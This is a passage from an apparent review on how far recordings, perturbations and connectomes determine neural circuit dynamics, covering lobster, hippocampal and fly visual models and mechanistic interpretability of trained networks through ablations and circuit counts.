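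Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with information about the circuit's layout, including a mask of which connections from the early area to the later one existed, but not their strengths or signs. The best new program recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition and the relative strengths of the connections. Its error in effective connectivity, which measures how a small change in each unit affects the others, was more than 30 times lower. It also generalised much better to the held-back condition.

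Part of this improvement was guaranteed because the mask ruled out recurrent connections in the later area. The recovered signs and strengths are stronger evidence, since the search had to find them from the activity. The unconstrained search failed even though no units were hidden. Its solution predicted activity in the familiar conditions so well that the real wiring would have reduced the prediction error very little. The mask supplied information that the search had not extracted from the activity. In other teacher-student tests, however, even students with the teacher's wiring can produce different activity if the properties of individual neurons are unknown.

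Lueckmann and colleagues also tested the true circuit without sensory input, and its predictions were worse than predicting each unit's recent average. Without the input, the circuit's activity faded to rest, while in the recording the visual stimulus kept it going. A researcher who ignored the input and chose the model with the lowest error would have rejected the true circuit.

### Testing fitted models with perturbations

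Networks that match in ordinary activity can respond differently when perturbed, so perturbations are a stricter test of a fitted model. Lueckmann and colleagues note that networks with biological constraints have outperformed generic RNNs at predicting the effects of optogenetic perturbations, which use light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off.

A simple case shows why such a perturbation is informative. Suppose two brain areas, A and B, are both active in half of all trials and both silent in the rest. In a feedforward circuit, an external input activates A in half the trials, and A activates B. In a recurrent circuit, each area has its own external input, which arrives independently in about 29 percent of trials, and either area can activate the other. At least one input arrives in half the trials, so both circuits produce the same activity. If an experimenter switches off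 B, A is still active in 50 percent of trials in the feedforward circuit, but in only 29 percent in the recurrent one.

Researchers built more detailed versions of these two circuits, each with 500 spiking neurons, and every neuron's average activity was almost the same in both. The researchers fitted generic RNNs and biologically constrained ones to ordinary trials. In the constrained networks, each neuron either excited or inhibited all its targets, and inhibitory neurons connected only to neurons in their own area. The researchers then compared the networks' responses when light activated or silenced area B.

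The generic networks fitted the ordinary trials better but did far worse on the perturbed ones. Silencing B barely changed how often A became active in the real circuits, but in the generic networks it made A active in every trial. The average error in the predicted change was 48.5 percentage points for the generic networks and 7 for the constrained ones. Most of the improvement came from the two rules about excitation and inhibition. Without the rule that inhibition stays local, for instance, the fitted network could contain false inhibitory connections from B to A, so light that activated B's inhibitory neurons would suppress A directly.

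The constrained networks also made better predictions for mice that had learned to lick after a touch on a whisker. The networks' average error was 16 percentage points, although they underestimated the effects of silencing three of the six areas. The researchers did not expect their method to recover individual synapses, so these results support the models' predictions about whole areas more than the details of their wiring.

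### Fitting models to perturbed activity

The optogenetic tests used perturbations only to judge already fitted models. Including perturbations in the training data can help determine the dynamics. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* that interventions can identify nonlinear latent dynamics up to the order, scale and zero point of the variables. These interventions set chosen latent variables to external values, which temporarily cuts those variables off from their usual causes. The proof requires, among other conditions, that for every pair of latent variables, some intervention affects one without the other.

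Tolle and colleagues applied the method to three simulated models of decision-making, whose ordinary trajectories can be indistinguishable. In the first, activity decays to a single resting state; the second has a line attractor, and the third has two stable states. They fitted linear and nonlinear models to data with interventions. The nonlinear model recovered all three systems, but the linear model recovered only the first two and merged the third's two stable states into one. In a similar system with two stable states, a nonlinear model trained without interventions also failed, this time because the data were insufficient.

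The published comparisons show the best of ten training runs for each model, chosen by similarity to the true dynamics. A researcher studying a real brain could not choose a run this way, because they wouldn't know the true dynamics. The proof also concerns latent variables rather than connections between neurons. Low-rank networks with different weights can share the same latent dynamics, so even recovering those dynamics perfectly would still not determine much of the connectivity.

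## Nervous systems with known wiring: variable circuits and undetermined activity

Researchers who fit a network to recordings usually have to infer the wiring, but in a few circuits anatomists know which neurons connect to which. Researchers can use these circuits to test how much connection strengths can vary without changing the behaviour, and how far the wiring determines the activity.

### One rhythm from many circuits

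Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied the pyloric circuit, which controls part of a lobster's stomach. Its neurons burst in a fixed order, starting with a pacemaker group (AB/PD), followed by the LP neuron and then the PY group. All the synapses are inhibitory. LP and PY tend to burst on rebound, when inhibition from the pacemaker wears off. Their timing therefore depends on the strength and speed of that inhibition, and on how readily each neuron rebounds.

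The simulated circuit had three model neurons, AB/PD, LP and PY, connected by seven synapses. AB/PD and LP each had five versions and PY had six, all of which behaved like real neurons isolated from the circuit. Each synapse took one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. Prinz and her co-authors simulated every combination of neuron versions and synapse strengths.

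| Requirement | Networks | Share of all networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order in every cycle | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measures of the rhythm within the range recorded from 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

These percentages depend on which strengths the simulations included, so they don't estimate how common such circuits would be in nature. The variety among the accepted networks is more informative, because together they included all 150 combinations of model neurons and every tested strength for six of the seven synapses.

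Stricter matching did little to reduce this variety. Prinz and colleagues chose a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm and looked for networks within 10 percent of each on all 15 measures. They found 534, 633 and 207 networks respectively, and most synapses still varied over the full range.

The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in half of all the simulated networks but in only 0.1 percent of the accepted ones. The synapse is also weak in real lobsters. Finding this constraint required examining the whole set of solutions rather than a single working model, as it did for the synapses Biswas and Fitzgerald call certain.

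The accepted networks matched only in their ordinary rhythm. Real pyloric circuits produce many other patterns in response to neuromodulators, chemicals that change the properties of neurons and synapses. Prinz and colleagues note that requiring correct responses to these chemicals could rule out some of the models. A simulation also can't show how much real animals vary, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out. Measurements of the same identified neuron in different animals provide some direct evidence of variation, showing severalfold differences in its membrane currents.

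### Similar performance, different roles for the same cells

Saini and Narayanan (2025), in *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation*, used a larger model to examine what this variety means for the role of a cell type. They simulated the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that turns similar inputs into less similar outputs. This function, called pattern separation, is thought to help keep similar memories distinct. Each network had 700 inputs, 3,600 granule cells that provided the output, 500 inhibitory basket cells, 50 inhibitory HIPP cells and 180 excitatory mossy cells.

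Saini and Narayanan generated 20,000 networks that differed only in eight synaptic weights, each setting the strength of one kind of connection. They gave every network 11 input patterns that changed gradually from one random pattern to another, then compared the correlations between outputs with those between inputs. Only 47 networks, or about 0.2 percent, separated the patterns well enough to pass all the tests.

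Although successful networks were rare, their weights were spread over much of the range searched. Most pairs of weights were only weakly correlated across the 47 networks. The main exception was that networks whose inputs strongly excited granule cells also tended to have strong inhibition from HIPP cells, which balanced the excitation.

Four of the networks had especially similar granule cell activity, with 60 to 63 percent of these cells silent in each. Yet no mossy cell fired in one of the four, because the connections from granule cells to mossy cells were too weak. In two others, every mossy cell fired. Recording only the granule cells would have revealed little of this difference.

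Saini and Narayanan then deleted each of the three other cell types in turn from all 47 networks. Deleting basket cells severely impaired pattern separation in every network, but deleting mossy or HIPP cells had a large effect in some networks and almost none in others.

Saini and Narayanan suggest that such variation could explain why experiments have given conflicting results about what these cells do. The simulations make this plausible, but they don't show that real animals differ in this way. The results may also conflict because the experiments used different methods.

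### Known wiring, unknown activity

In the pyloric simulations, networks with identical synapses but different model neurons produced very different patterns. In one network, LP fired continuously while the other neurons were silent, and in another the bursts were irregular. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* later examined 100 versions of a similar circuit and found that the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own membrane properties. A complete map of a circuit's synapses, called a connectome, may therefore not be enough to determine its activity.

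A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. The review *Connectomes* (2026) explains that modellers must add the sign and strength of each connection. They infer the sign from the neurotransmitter a neuron probably releases and estimate the strength from the number of synapses. They also need to know how each neuron responds to its input.

For example, suppose a neuron excites itself through a connection of strength 0.8, and its firing rate is its input current multiplied by an unknown gain g. Its activity then fades with a time constant of 1/(1 − 0.8g), in units of its own membrane time constant. This is 1.7 when g is 0.5, 5 when g is 1, and 25 when g is 1.2. At a gain of 1.25 the activity never fades, so the same wiring can produce either a brief response or a permanent memory, depending on the gain.

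Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem with teacher-student tests. Unlike the students in the previous section, theirs had the teacher's exact connectivity matrix. What they lacked were the properties of individual neurons, such as gains and biases. A network of this kind can be written as

τ dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(gⱼhⱼ + bⱼ) + external input

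where W is the same for teacher and student, but the gains g and biases b may differ. With 1,000 neurons, the student has to find 2,000 gains and biases, compared with a million recurrent weights if the wiring were unknown.

Even so, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that the connectome and the task together are often not enough to determine the dynamics. Suppose a teacher network and a student network each have an input connected to two linear units, which both connect to an output, and every connection has weight 1. The teacher's units have gains of 1 and 0.2, and the student's both have a gain of 0.6. Both networks multiply the input by 1.2, so they perform the task identically, but their units respond differently.

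Recording unit 1 would remove the ambiguity. Its response would show that its gain is 1, so unit 2's gain must be 0.2 to give the total of 1.2. If the student's weights were free to vary, the same recording would not determine unit 2's activity, because unit 2's output weight could compensate for a larger or reversed response.

### How many neurons must be recorded

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that students trained on a small number of recorded neurons could predict the activity of unrecorded ones well above chance. The minimum number of recorded neurons depends on the dimensionality of the network's dynamics, not on the number of neurons in the network. Students without the connectome failed to predict the unrecorded activity.

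In a low-rank network with known wiring, the number of neurons that must be measured to determine all the recurrent currents need not grow with the size of the network. If the connectivity matrix has rank two, every neuron's recurrent current is a combination of the same two latent variables, κ₁ and κ₂, and the wiring determines the combination. For example, the currents might be κ₁ in neuron 1, κ₁ + κ₂ in neuron 2, and 2κ₁ − κ₂ in neuron 3. If an experimenter measures currents of 0.4 and 0.7 in neurons 1 and 2, then κ₁ is 0.4 and κ₂ is 0.3, so the current in neuron 3 must be 0.5. The same two measurements would determine the recurrent current in every other neuron, however large the network. An experimenter who didn't know the wiring would not know how to combine the latent variables for neuron 3.

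The predictions also depend on which neurons are recorded. If neuron 4 receives a current of 2κ₁, recording neurons 1 and 4 gives no information about κ₂. The example is simpler than a real experiment, where firing rates also depend on each neuron's unknown gain and bias. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which neurons to record to improve the predictions most.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied their approach to several teachers, including two based on fruit fly connectomes: a circuit for movement in the larva and the adult's head-direction system, which tracks which way the fly is facing. These two teachers used real wiring, but their activity was simulated. If real neurons follow different equations from the student's, recording a few of them may not be enough.

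### Predicting responses in the fly's visual system

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, made predictions about real neurons without using any recordings of their activity. Their model covers 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. It contains 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron's voltage V follows

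τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ σᵢⱼ Nᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + Vᵢ(rest) + eᵢ

Here N is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, σ is their sign, and α is the strength of a single synapse. The function f is the rectified linear function, V(rest) is the resting voltage, and e is the visual input, which only the photoreceptors receive.

The connectome supplied N, while data on neurotransmitters and receptors supplied most of the signs. All neurons of a type shared a time constant and a resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types shared a value of α. This left only 734 free parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues used gradient descent to train these parameters, together with a decoder, to estimate the motion in film clips. The decoder received only the network's current activity, so the network's own dynamics had to compare images over time.

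They trained 50 models and compared them with the results of 26 experimental studies. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or darker. The median response across the 50 models was correct for all 32, and the model with the lowest task error was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark edges.

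Models with the right wiring but random values for the 734 parameters still predicted cells' preference for brighter or darker light well, but not the direction of motion to which they responded. The wiring and signs therefore seem almost enough to determine the brightness preference, whereas direction also depends on training. Models that had only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells, predicted activity poorly even after training.

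### Disagreement among the 50 models

The median concealed some large disagreements. T4c cells in real flies respond to upward motion, but the 50 models fell into three groups.

| T4c response in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

For comparison, Liu (*When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, 2026) calculates that a model that outputs no motion would have an error of 5.77. The difference in error between the correct direction and its opposite is tiny, so task performance is a weak guide to which model is right. Lappalainen and colleagues did find that models with lower errors tended to have more realistic motion responses, with a correlation of 0.60. But Dhawan (*FlyHack*, 2026) cites later work by Karaneen and colleagues, who retrained such models and found that those with similar task performance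 did not reliably have realistic responses.

The upward and downward groups used different mechanisms. T4 cells receive inhibition from Mi4 cells on one side and Mi9 cells on the other. In models with the correct direction, Mi4 responds to brighter light and Mi9 to darker light, as in the fly, while models with the opposite direction reverse these preferences. Selecting only the models with the correct T4c direction was enough to correct the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9, so a recording of one cell type resolved the activity of two others, much as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory predicts.

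Silencing cells revealed further differences between the models. When Dhawan silenced the output of T4 and T5 cells, the fly's main motion detectors, 40 of the 50 models could perform the tested motion task on at most two of eight film clips. The other ten could still perform it on at least three, so they depended less on these cells.

The possible solutions may also vary more than the 50 models do. Lappalainen and colleagues started all the models from the same parameter values, so the differences presumably came from randomness during training. Other starting values might lead to other solutions.

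### Why sparse wiring helps

Most pairs of neurons in a brain are not connected. Lappalainen and colleagues tested whether this sparsity helps predict neurons' responses from their wiring. They built feedforward networks that recognised handwritten digits, 25 at each level of connectivity. They then trained new networks on the same task, giving them the original wiring but not the connection strengths, and compared the responses of matching neurons in the original and new networks.

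The median correlation was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 percent did. Each missing connection leaves training with one fewer weight it can use to build a different solution. When the new networks also received noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly model falls between these cases, because synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types but not their absolute strengths.

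When a connectome shows which weights are zero, sparsity reduces the number of unknowns. An experimenter with only a recording has to infer the zeros from activity that may not be varied enough to reveal them. The benefit of sparsity here is therefore consistent with Casolo and colleagues' finding that sparse linear systems are harder to identify from a single trajectory.

### How wiring can be both informative and insufficient

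The fly model's success is compatible with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's conclusion that wiring and a task often don't determine activity, partly because Lappalainen and colleagues assumed much more about individual neurons. They treated cells of the same type as alike, so their model had only 734 parameters in total. Giving every neuron its own gain and bias would have required more than 91,000 parameters for those alone. This assumption was essential. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged the types into three broad groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became about as poor as those of models with random parameters.

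The fly study also used an easier test than predicting the full activity of every neuron. Whether a cell prefers brighter or darker light has only two possible answers, and the median of 50 models can be right even when many of them are wrong. Where the models disagreed, as they did for T4c, the fly results show the same ambiguity that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar describe.

How much the wiring determines also depends on the circuit. Liu tested models of the fly's head-direction system with 400 settings of six unmeasured parameters. With the real wiring, the model could store a direction in darkness at 42 percent of the settings, while two kinds of randomly rewired network could not at any setting. The specific wiring thus seems necessary for this function in the model, but it works only with suitable neurons and synapses.

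Liu's results for the mushroom body, where flies learn about odours, were less stable. The model with the real output wiring was more accurate at remembering odours than one with shuffled wiring, by 0.09, even when Liu tuned the unmeasured parameters separately for each. When Liu allowed only parameters consistent with experiments, the model with shuffled wiring was more accurate by 0.09. The result depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype. At the shares that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring almost never learned. Since real flies do learn, the model is probably missing something, and the comparison provides little evidence about the fly's wiring.

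### What applies to artificial networks

In an artificial network, the gains, biases, time constants and activation functions are known, as well as the weights. Anyone can therefore simulate the activity of every unit for any input, without recording a subset of units to infer the rest. The activity is ambiguous only if someone tries to interpret the connectivity matrix without these other parameters.

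Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, prove that the same recurrent weights can support many different computations. They fix the input, recurrent and output weights of a ReLU network at random values and adjust only the biases and the starting state. If the network is wide enough, it can almost certainly approximate any system in a broad class of smooth dynamical systems over a finite time. The proof uses strongly negative biases to silence most units, leaving a smaller network with suitable weights.

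The proof uses enormous widths, but the effect also occurs in networks of practical size. Williams and colleagues took a feedforward network with 32,000 hidden units, kept the same random weights for seven image classification tasks, and trained a separate set of biases for each task. On most tasks, it performed about as well as a fully trained network of the same size.

Biases also affect how strongly connections transmit small changes in small tanh networks. If a bias keeps a unit's total input near 2, where the tanh curve is almost flat, a connection of 0.8 from that unit transmits small changes in that input as weakly as a connection of about 0.06 would if the total input were near zero.

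The variety found in the pyloric and dentate gyrus models also appears in the populations of trained networks described earlier. Deletion experiments on several networks can help show which roles the networks share.

Liu's work on the fly vision model also suggests that rearranging a network's weights can make it fail even if the original arrangement was not necessary, because the other parameters may no longer fit. Liu reversed the direction of every spatial offset in the wiring, which is equivalent to rotating the model's view by 180 degrees. With an adjusted decoder, this mirrored network can perform almost as well as the original, with a median error of at most 5.36 compared with 5.25. But when Liu kept the original decoder, the error rose to 7.01, worse than the 5.74 of a network with scrambled spatial connections. After 2,000 steps of retraining, the mirrored network still had a higher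 error than the scrambled one.

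## What can be read off one trained network's weights

Because all the parameters of an artificial network are known, its weights show exactly what it will do next from any state, including states it has never visited. This holds even if other weight matrices could produce the same outputs. Claims that go beyond what this particular network does are harder to justify from its weights.

### Three claims

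Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered an RNN that had learned to play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network stores its planned moves in groups of units that they call path channels. Each channel has a direction, and high activity at a location means the network will push a box there in that direction. The weights between path channels encode how each move changes a box's position, and they extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

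A reader could draw three different claims from this:

- This network plans with path channels.
- Any network that plays Sokoban well must plan with path channels.
- A human player's brain, or another trained model, plans in a similar way.

The weights of one network can establish a claim only about that network. A single counterexample would refute a claim about all networks, but confirming such a claim would require a proof that covers every solution, such as Biswas and Fitzgerald's test for certain synapses.

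A claim about how a brain or another model works requires measurements inside that system. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feedforward chain that respond to every input with the same output probabilities after a fixed delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay could not tell them apart, however many trials were run. Recording one interior unit as well would give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network in about 17 trials.

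Even a claim about one network often depends on the further assumption that every connection visible in the weight matrix has an effect. Ablation experiments test this assumption by deleting part of a network and measuring what changes.

### Dräger's ablations

Dräger (*Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, 2026) deleted connections between patterns of activity instead of between units. The patterns come from the Schur decomposition, which describes any matrix with a list of mutually perpendicular patterns. Each pattern drives itself, with a strength given by its eigenvalue, and may also drive patterns earlier in the list, through connections called couplings. It never drives later patterns, except that patterns with complex eigenvalues come in pairs that drive each other.

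Two of the small circuits from the uniqueness section show the difference. The one-way circuit, with rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0, 0.2), is already in Schur form. Its patterns are the two units themselves, with eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2 and a coupling of 0.3 between them. In the reciprocal circuit, one pattern is both units together and the other is the units in opposition. These patterns have the same eigenvalues but no coupling, although the two units connect to each other.

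Dräger ordered the patterns by eigenvalue magnitude, largest first, and grouped those with magnitudes at least 90 percent of the largest as the leading group. Dräger then deleted the couplings within the leading group, within the remaining group, or from the remaining group to the leading one, without retraining or adjusting the readout.

In the main task, a tanh network received a sequence of eight symbols, each made of eight values of +1 or −1, and then had to replay it without further input. Dräger measured accuracy over the first 128 symbols of the replay, where guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the results for a 72-unit network with no constraints on its recurrent weights during training.

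| Couplings removed | Replay accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Within the remaining group | 1.00 |
| Within the leading group | 0.88 |
| From the remaining group to the leading group | 0.64 |
| All three | 0.62 |

A second network learned the task equally well under a constraint that kept its matrix normal, so it had almost no couplings to delete. The same ablations left its accuracy at 1.00. A reader of the first network's weights could correctly conclude that it depends on its couplings from weaker patterns to stronger ones, but not that the task requires them.

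The harmless ablation was also small. The leading group has 64 patterns and the remaining group has eight, so at most 28 of the roughly 2,500 possible couplings lie within the remaining group. The result therefore shows only that some of the visible structure is dispensable.

Dräger repeated the ablations in 64-unit networks on three other tasks, with three networks per task. Error is measured as a share of the target's variance, so an error of 1 is as bad as always outputting the target's average.

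| Task | Error before ablation | Increase without couplings within the remaining group | Increase without couplings from the remaining group to the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Sine wave generation | 0.004 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

Removing the couplings that the copying network could do without caused the most damage in sine wave generation and context-dependent integration. Removing couplings within the leading group harmed copying but had little effect on the flip-flop and sine wave networks. A rule about which couplings are safe to ignore in one task therefore can't be applied to another.

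Dräger offers another explanation for the harmless deletions. These tasks are simple enough that activity may occupy only a few directions, and a deleted coupling may not have acted on any of them. The experiments don't distinguish this from the possibility that the coupling acts on the activity but has no role in the computation. The difference would matter if the inputs changed, because a coupling that didn't act on the old activity could act on the new activity. The experiments also used only two networks for the copy task and three for each of the others, so they provide little evidence about how common each pattern of dependence is.

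### How much of a weight matrix does anything?

Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, looked for the parts of a matrix that move the network's state during a task. To remove a direction a, where a is a list of length 1, they replaced W with

W − a(aᵀW)

which stops the recurrent input from pushing the state along a. They measured how far this shifted the next state at more than 100 points along the network's usual trajectories, then kept the directions with the largest effects.

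In networks of 100 units, 15 directions were enough for context-dependent integration and 29 for sine wave generation. Ranking directions by the size of the weights instead, as a reader of the raw matrix might, required 88 and 86 in two example networks. The standard for "enough" was generous, allowing up to four times the original error, but the gap between the two rankings is large and held across 20 networks per task.

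In one network, adding a component of the weights made performance worse. With the 60 largest components, the network made both choices in the integration task correctly, but with the 61st added, it made the same choice whatever the evidence. The extra component slightly changed the motion of the network's state near the start of the trial, and nothing later corrected the change. The effect of a component therefore depends on which others are present.

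Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, found similar dependence among individual connections. They removed connections from networks trained on eight cognitive tasks, without retraining. Random removal brought performance close to chance even when they removed few connections. Yet a rule that considered activity as well as weight preserved much of the performance after removing 60 percent of the connections, and some of it after removing 80 percent. The rule keeps an excitatory connection with a probability proportional to

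weight × variance of the difference between the two units' activities

If two units already fluctuate together, other paths probably link them, so the pruning rule is more likely to remove their direct connection. The rule also strengthens the connections that remain, and many connections could be removed together only because of this compensation. Their removal is therefore not evidence that they did nothing in the original network.

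### How many explanations fit one network?

A list of 10,000 weights fully describes a network's recurrence, but few people would call it an explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for something shorter, an understandable algorithm inside the trained network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the field's criteria, using feedforward networks small enough to check nearly every candidate.

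The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to pass one of two kinds of test.

The circuit-first test starts with a circuit, a part of the network that gives all the right answers when run alone. Each unit in the circuit must then be labelled with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that is consistent with the labels of the units feeding it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 such circuits in the network, with an average of 536 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

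The algorithm-first test starts with a proposed sequence of logic gates and searches for units that carry its intermediate values. After matching changes to an intermediate value and its units, the algorithm and the network must always give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both passed, and they could be matched to the units in 159 ways.

A circuit can be labelled in more than one way. In a similar network, one unit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. The unit computes "not both" if activity above −0.003 counts as "on", but "neither" if the cutoff is 0.321. Although the weights determine the unit's activity exactly, they don't determine which cutoff to use.

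As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations (labelled circuits) rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which fits the idea that more demanding tasks leave fewer options. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

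These counts probably overstate the disagreement. In one network, two of the algorithms that passed were "at least one, and not both" and "neither 'both' nor 'none'". These are the same explanation, because they use the same units with the labels reversed. But the network also had real redundancy, since two of its units each carried "at least one" and either could fill that role.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether uniqueness matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions, without practical trouble. This view is persuasive when the goal is to predict the result of a particular intervention and every surviving explanation predicts the same one. It is less persuasive when someone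 wants to know which unit to edit, because if units are redundant, editing one of them may have no effect.

### Tests on recurrent networks, and replies from 2026

He and colleagues trained 30 gated recurrent networks to output whether the number of 1s so far in a binary sequence was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. They then ran each network on one sequence, replaced the activity of some units with the same units' activity from a second sequence, and continued with the same inputs. If the output now followed the second sequence, those units carried the stored answer.

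They did this for every possible set of units. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. A researcher could therefore establish how many units carried one network's answer, but that number would often be wrong for another network. In ten networks, the number changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

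Most of the other recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying a token from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the input tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but each also worked on the other inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, they also trained small transformers to use different components for two rules, and the tests distinguished them.

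*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite result, that circuits found under different analysis choices are not functionally interchangeable. That study varied seven such choices, whereas Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and repeated the same kind of search. Both results could hold if repeated searches find variants of one circuit, while searches that define a good circuit differently find a different one.

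The size of the components also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are consistent within a task but barely differ between tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but not consistent within it.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an explanation, without having to choose one. Their method alters parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether the altered versions' internal activity resembles the other model's as closely as it resembles the original's. In transformers built to follow known procedures, pairs that used different sorting procedures had an average score of 0.43, while pairs in which one sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. Such a test is close to what someone needs before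 extending a claim from one network to another, although nobody has yet shown that it works for recurrent networks.

### A procedure, with an example

Suppose each event in a task sends a pulse of +1 or −1 through two input channels at once, and a network must keep outputting the sign of the latest event. Three training runs each produce a network of two tanh units. Each unit receives its own channel with an input weight of 3, and the output is the average of the two units. The exception is unit 2 in one of the networks, network B, which has the opposite sign, so its input and readout weights are negative. In each network, the two units have equal self-connections and equal connections to each other.

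| Network | Self-connection, connection to the other unit | After fixing signs | After projection | Output if a stored −1 meets a +1 pulse in one channel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5, −0.5 | 2.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 1.2, −0.8 | 1.2, 0.8 | 1, 1 | −0.96 |
| C | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

All three networks perform the task identically, holding the output at 0.96 or −0.96. A reader of the raw weights would report mutual inhibition in A and B but no interaction in C.

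**Removing the symmetries** can change how a weight is interpreted. Flipping the sign of unit 2 in network B makes all its input weights positive, so its apparent inhibition becomes excitation. In a larger network, this step also includes matching the units' numbering, deleting idle or duplicate units, and fixing the scale of any ReLU units. The search may not find the best matching when the network is large. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) shows that weights can also be interchangeable without an exact symmetry. Two units with different permitted connections may still compute the same thing on the inputs they actually receive. For example, a unit with no connection to one pixel may be able to use correlated pixels instead.

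The two units always have equal activity during the task, so only the sum of each unit's incoming weights matters. This sum is 2 in every network, and projecting the weights onto the visited activity divides it equally, so all four connections become 1. The inhibition in network A disappears because it has an effect only when the two units' activities differ.

Projection discards information about how the network would behave elsewhere. If a pulse arrives in only one channel, B returns to its old value, while the units in A and C end up holding opposite values. The discarded part can also include overlaps that don't affect the loss but do affect later learning.

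In real networks, deciding which directions of activity count as visited takes judgement, and variance is a poor guide. In one of Hawes and Nolan's navigation networks, the sixth-largest direction of activity accounted for only 4.1 percent of the variance, but holding it at zero reduced performance on trials without a visual cue by 93 percent. The choice of sample points also matters. The directions Krause and colleagues found were much less useful when they sampled states at random instead of along the network's trajectories.

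Ablations should be done in the trained network, using the projection to choose which patterns to remove. Removing the part of the weights that acts on equal activity makes all three networks forget the event one step after the pulse. Deleting only the connections between units leaves the memory intact in A and C, and weakens the output to about 0.66 in B. The same deletion in the projected matrix would make the memory fade, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the memory in all three trained networks depends on those connections.

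Ablation can mislead in several other ways.

- Setting activity to zero may remove a constant signal instead of information. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in a language model whose removal reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27 percent. Replacing their activity with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Substituting typical values is a useful check for this.
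- Other parts may be able to do the same job. In Yavuz's second experiment, changing the activity of 12 neurons altered the model's answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do this alone.
- Deleting one part changes the inputs to the rest. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits in language models. In 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the search method, the usual score preferred the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors.
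- The test inputs may not need the deleted part. Five components of the weight matrix earned Hawes and Nolan's networks most rewards at familiar speeds, but at half the usual speed even 128 earned none on trials without a cue.

Repeating the training with different seeds can show which features of the weights recur. All three networks have a total incoming weight of 2, and all lose their memory without it. The connection between the units is negative in one, positive in another and absent in the third. In larger networks, one can keep the connections that appear in most runs, as Makou and colleagues suggest for repeated searches within one model. More seeds can't reveal solutions that a training procedure never finds, so it helps to vary the training method, as Dräger did with the constrained copying network, and the activation function.

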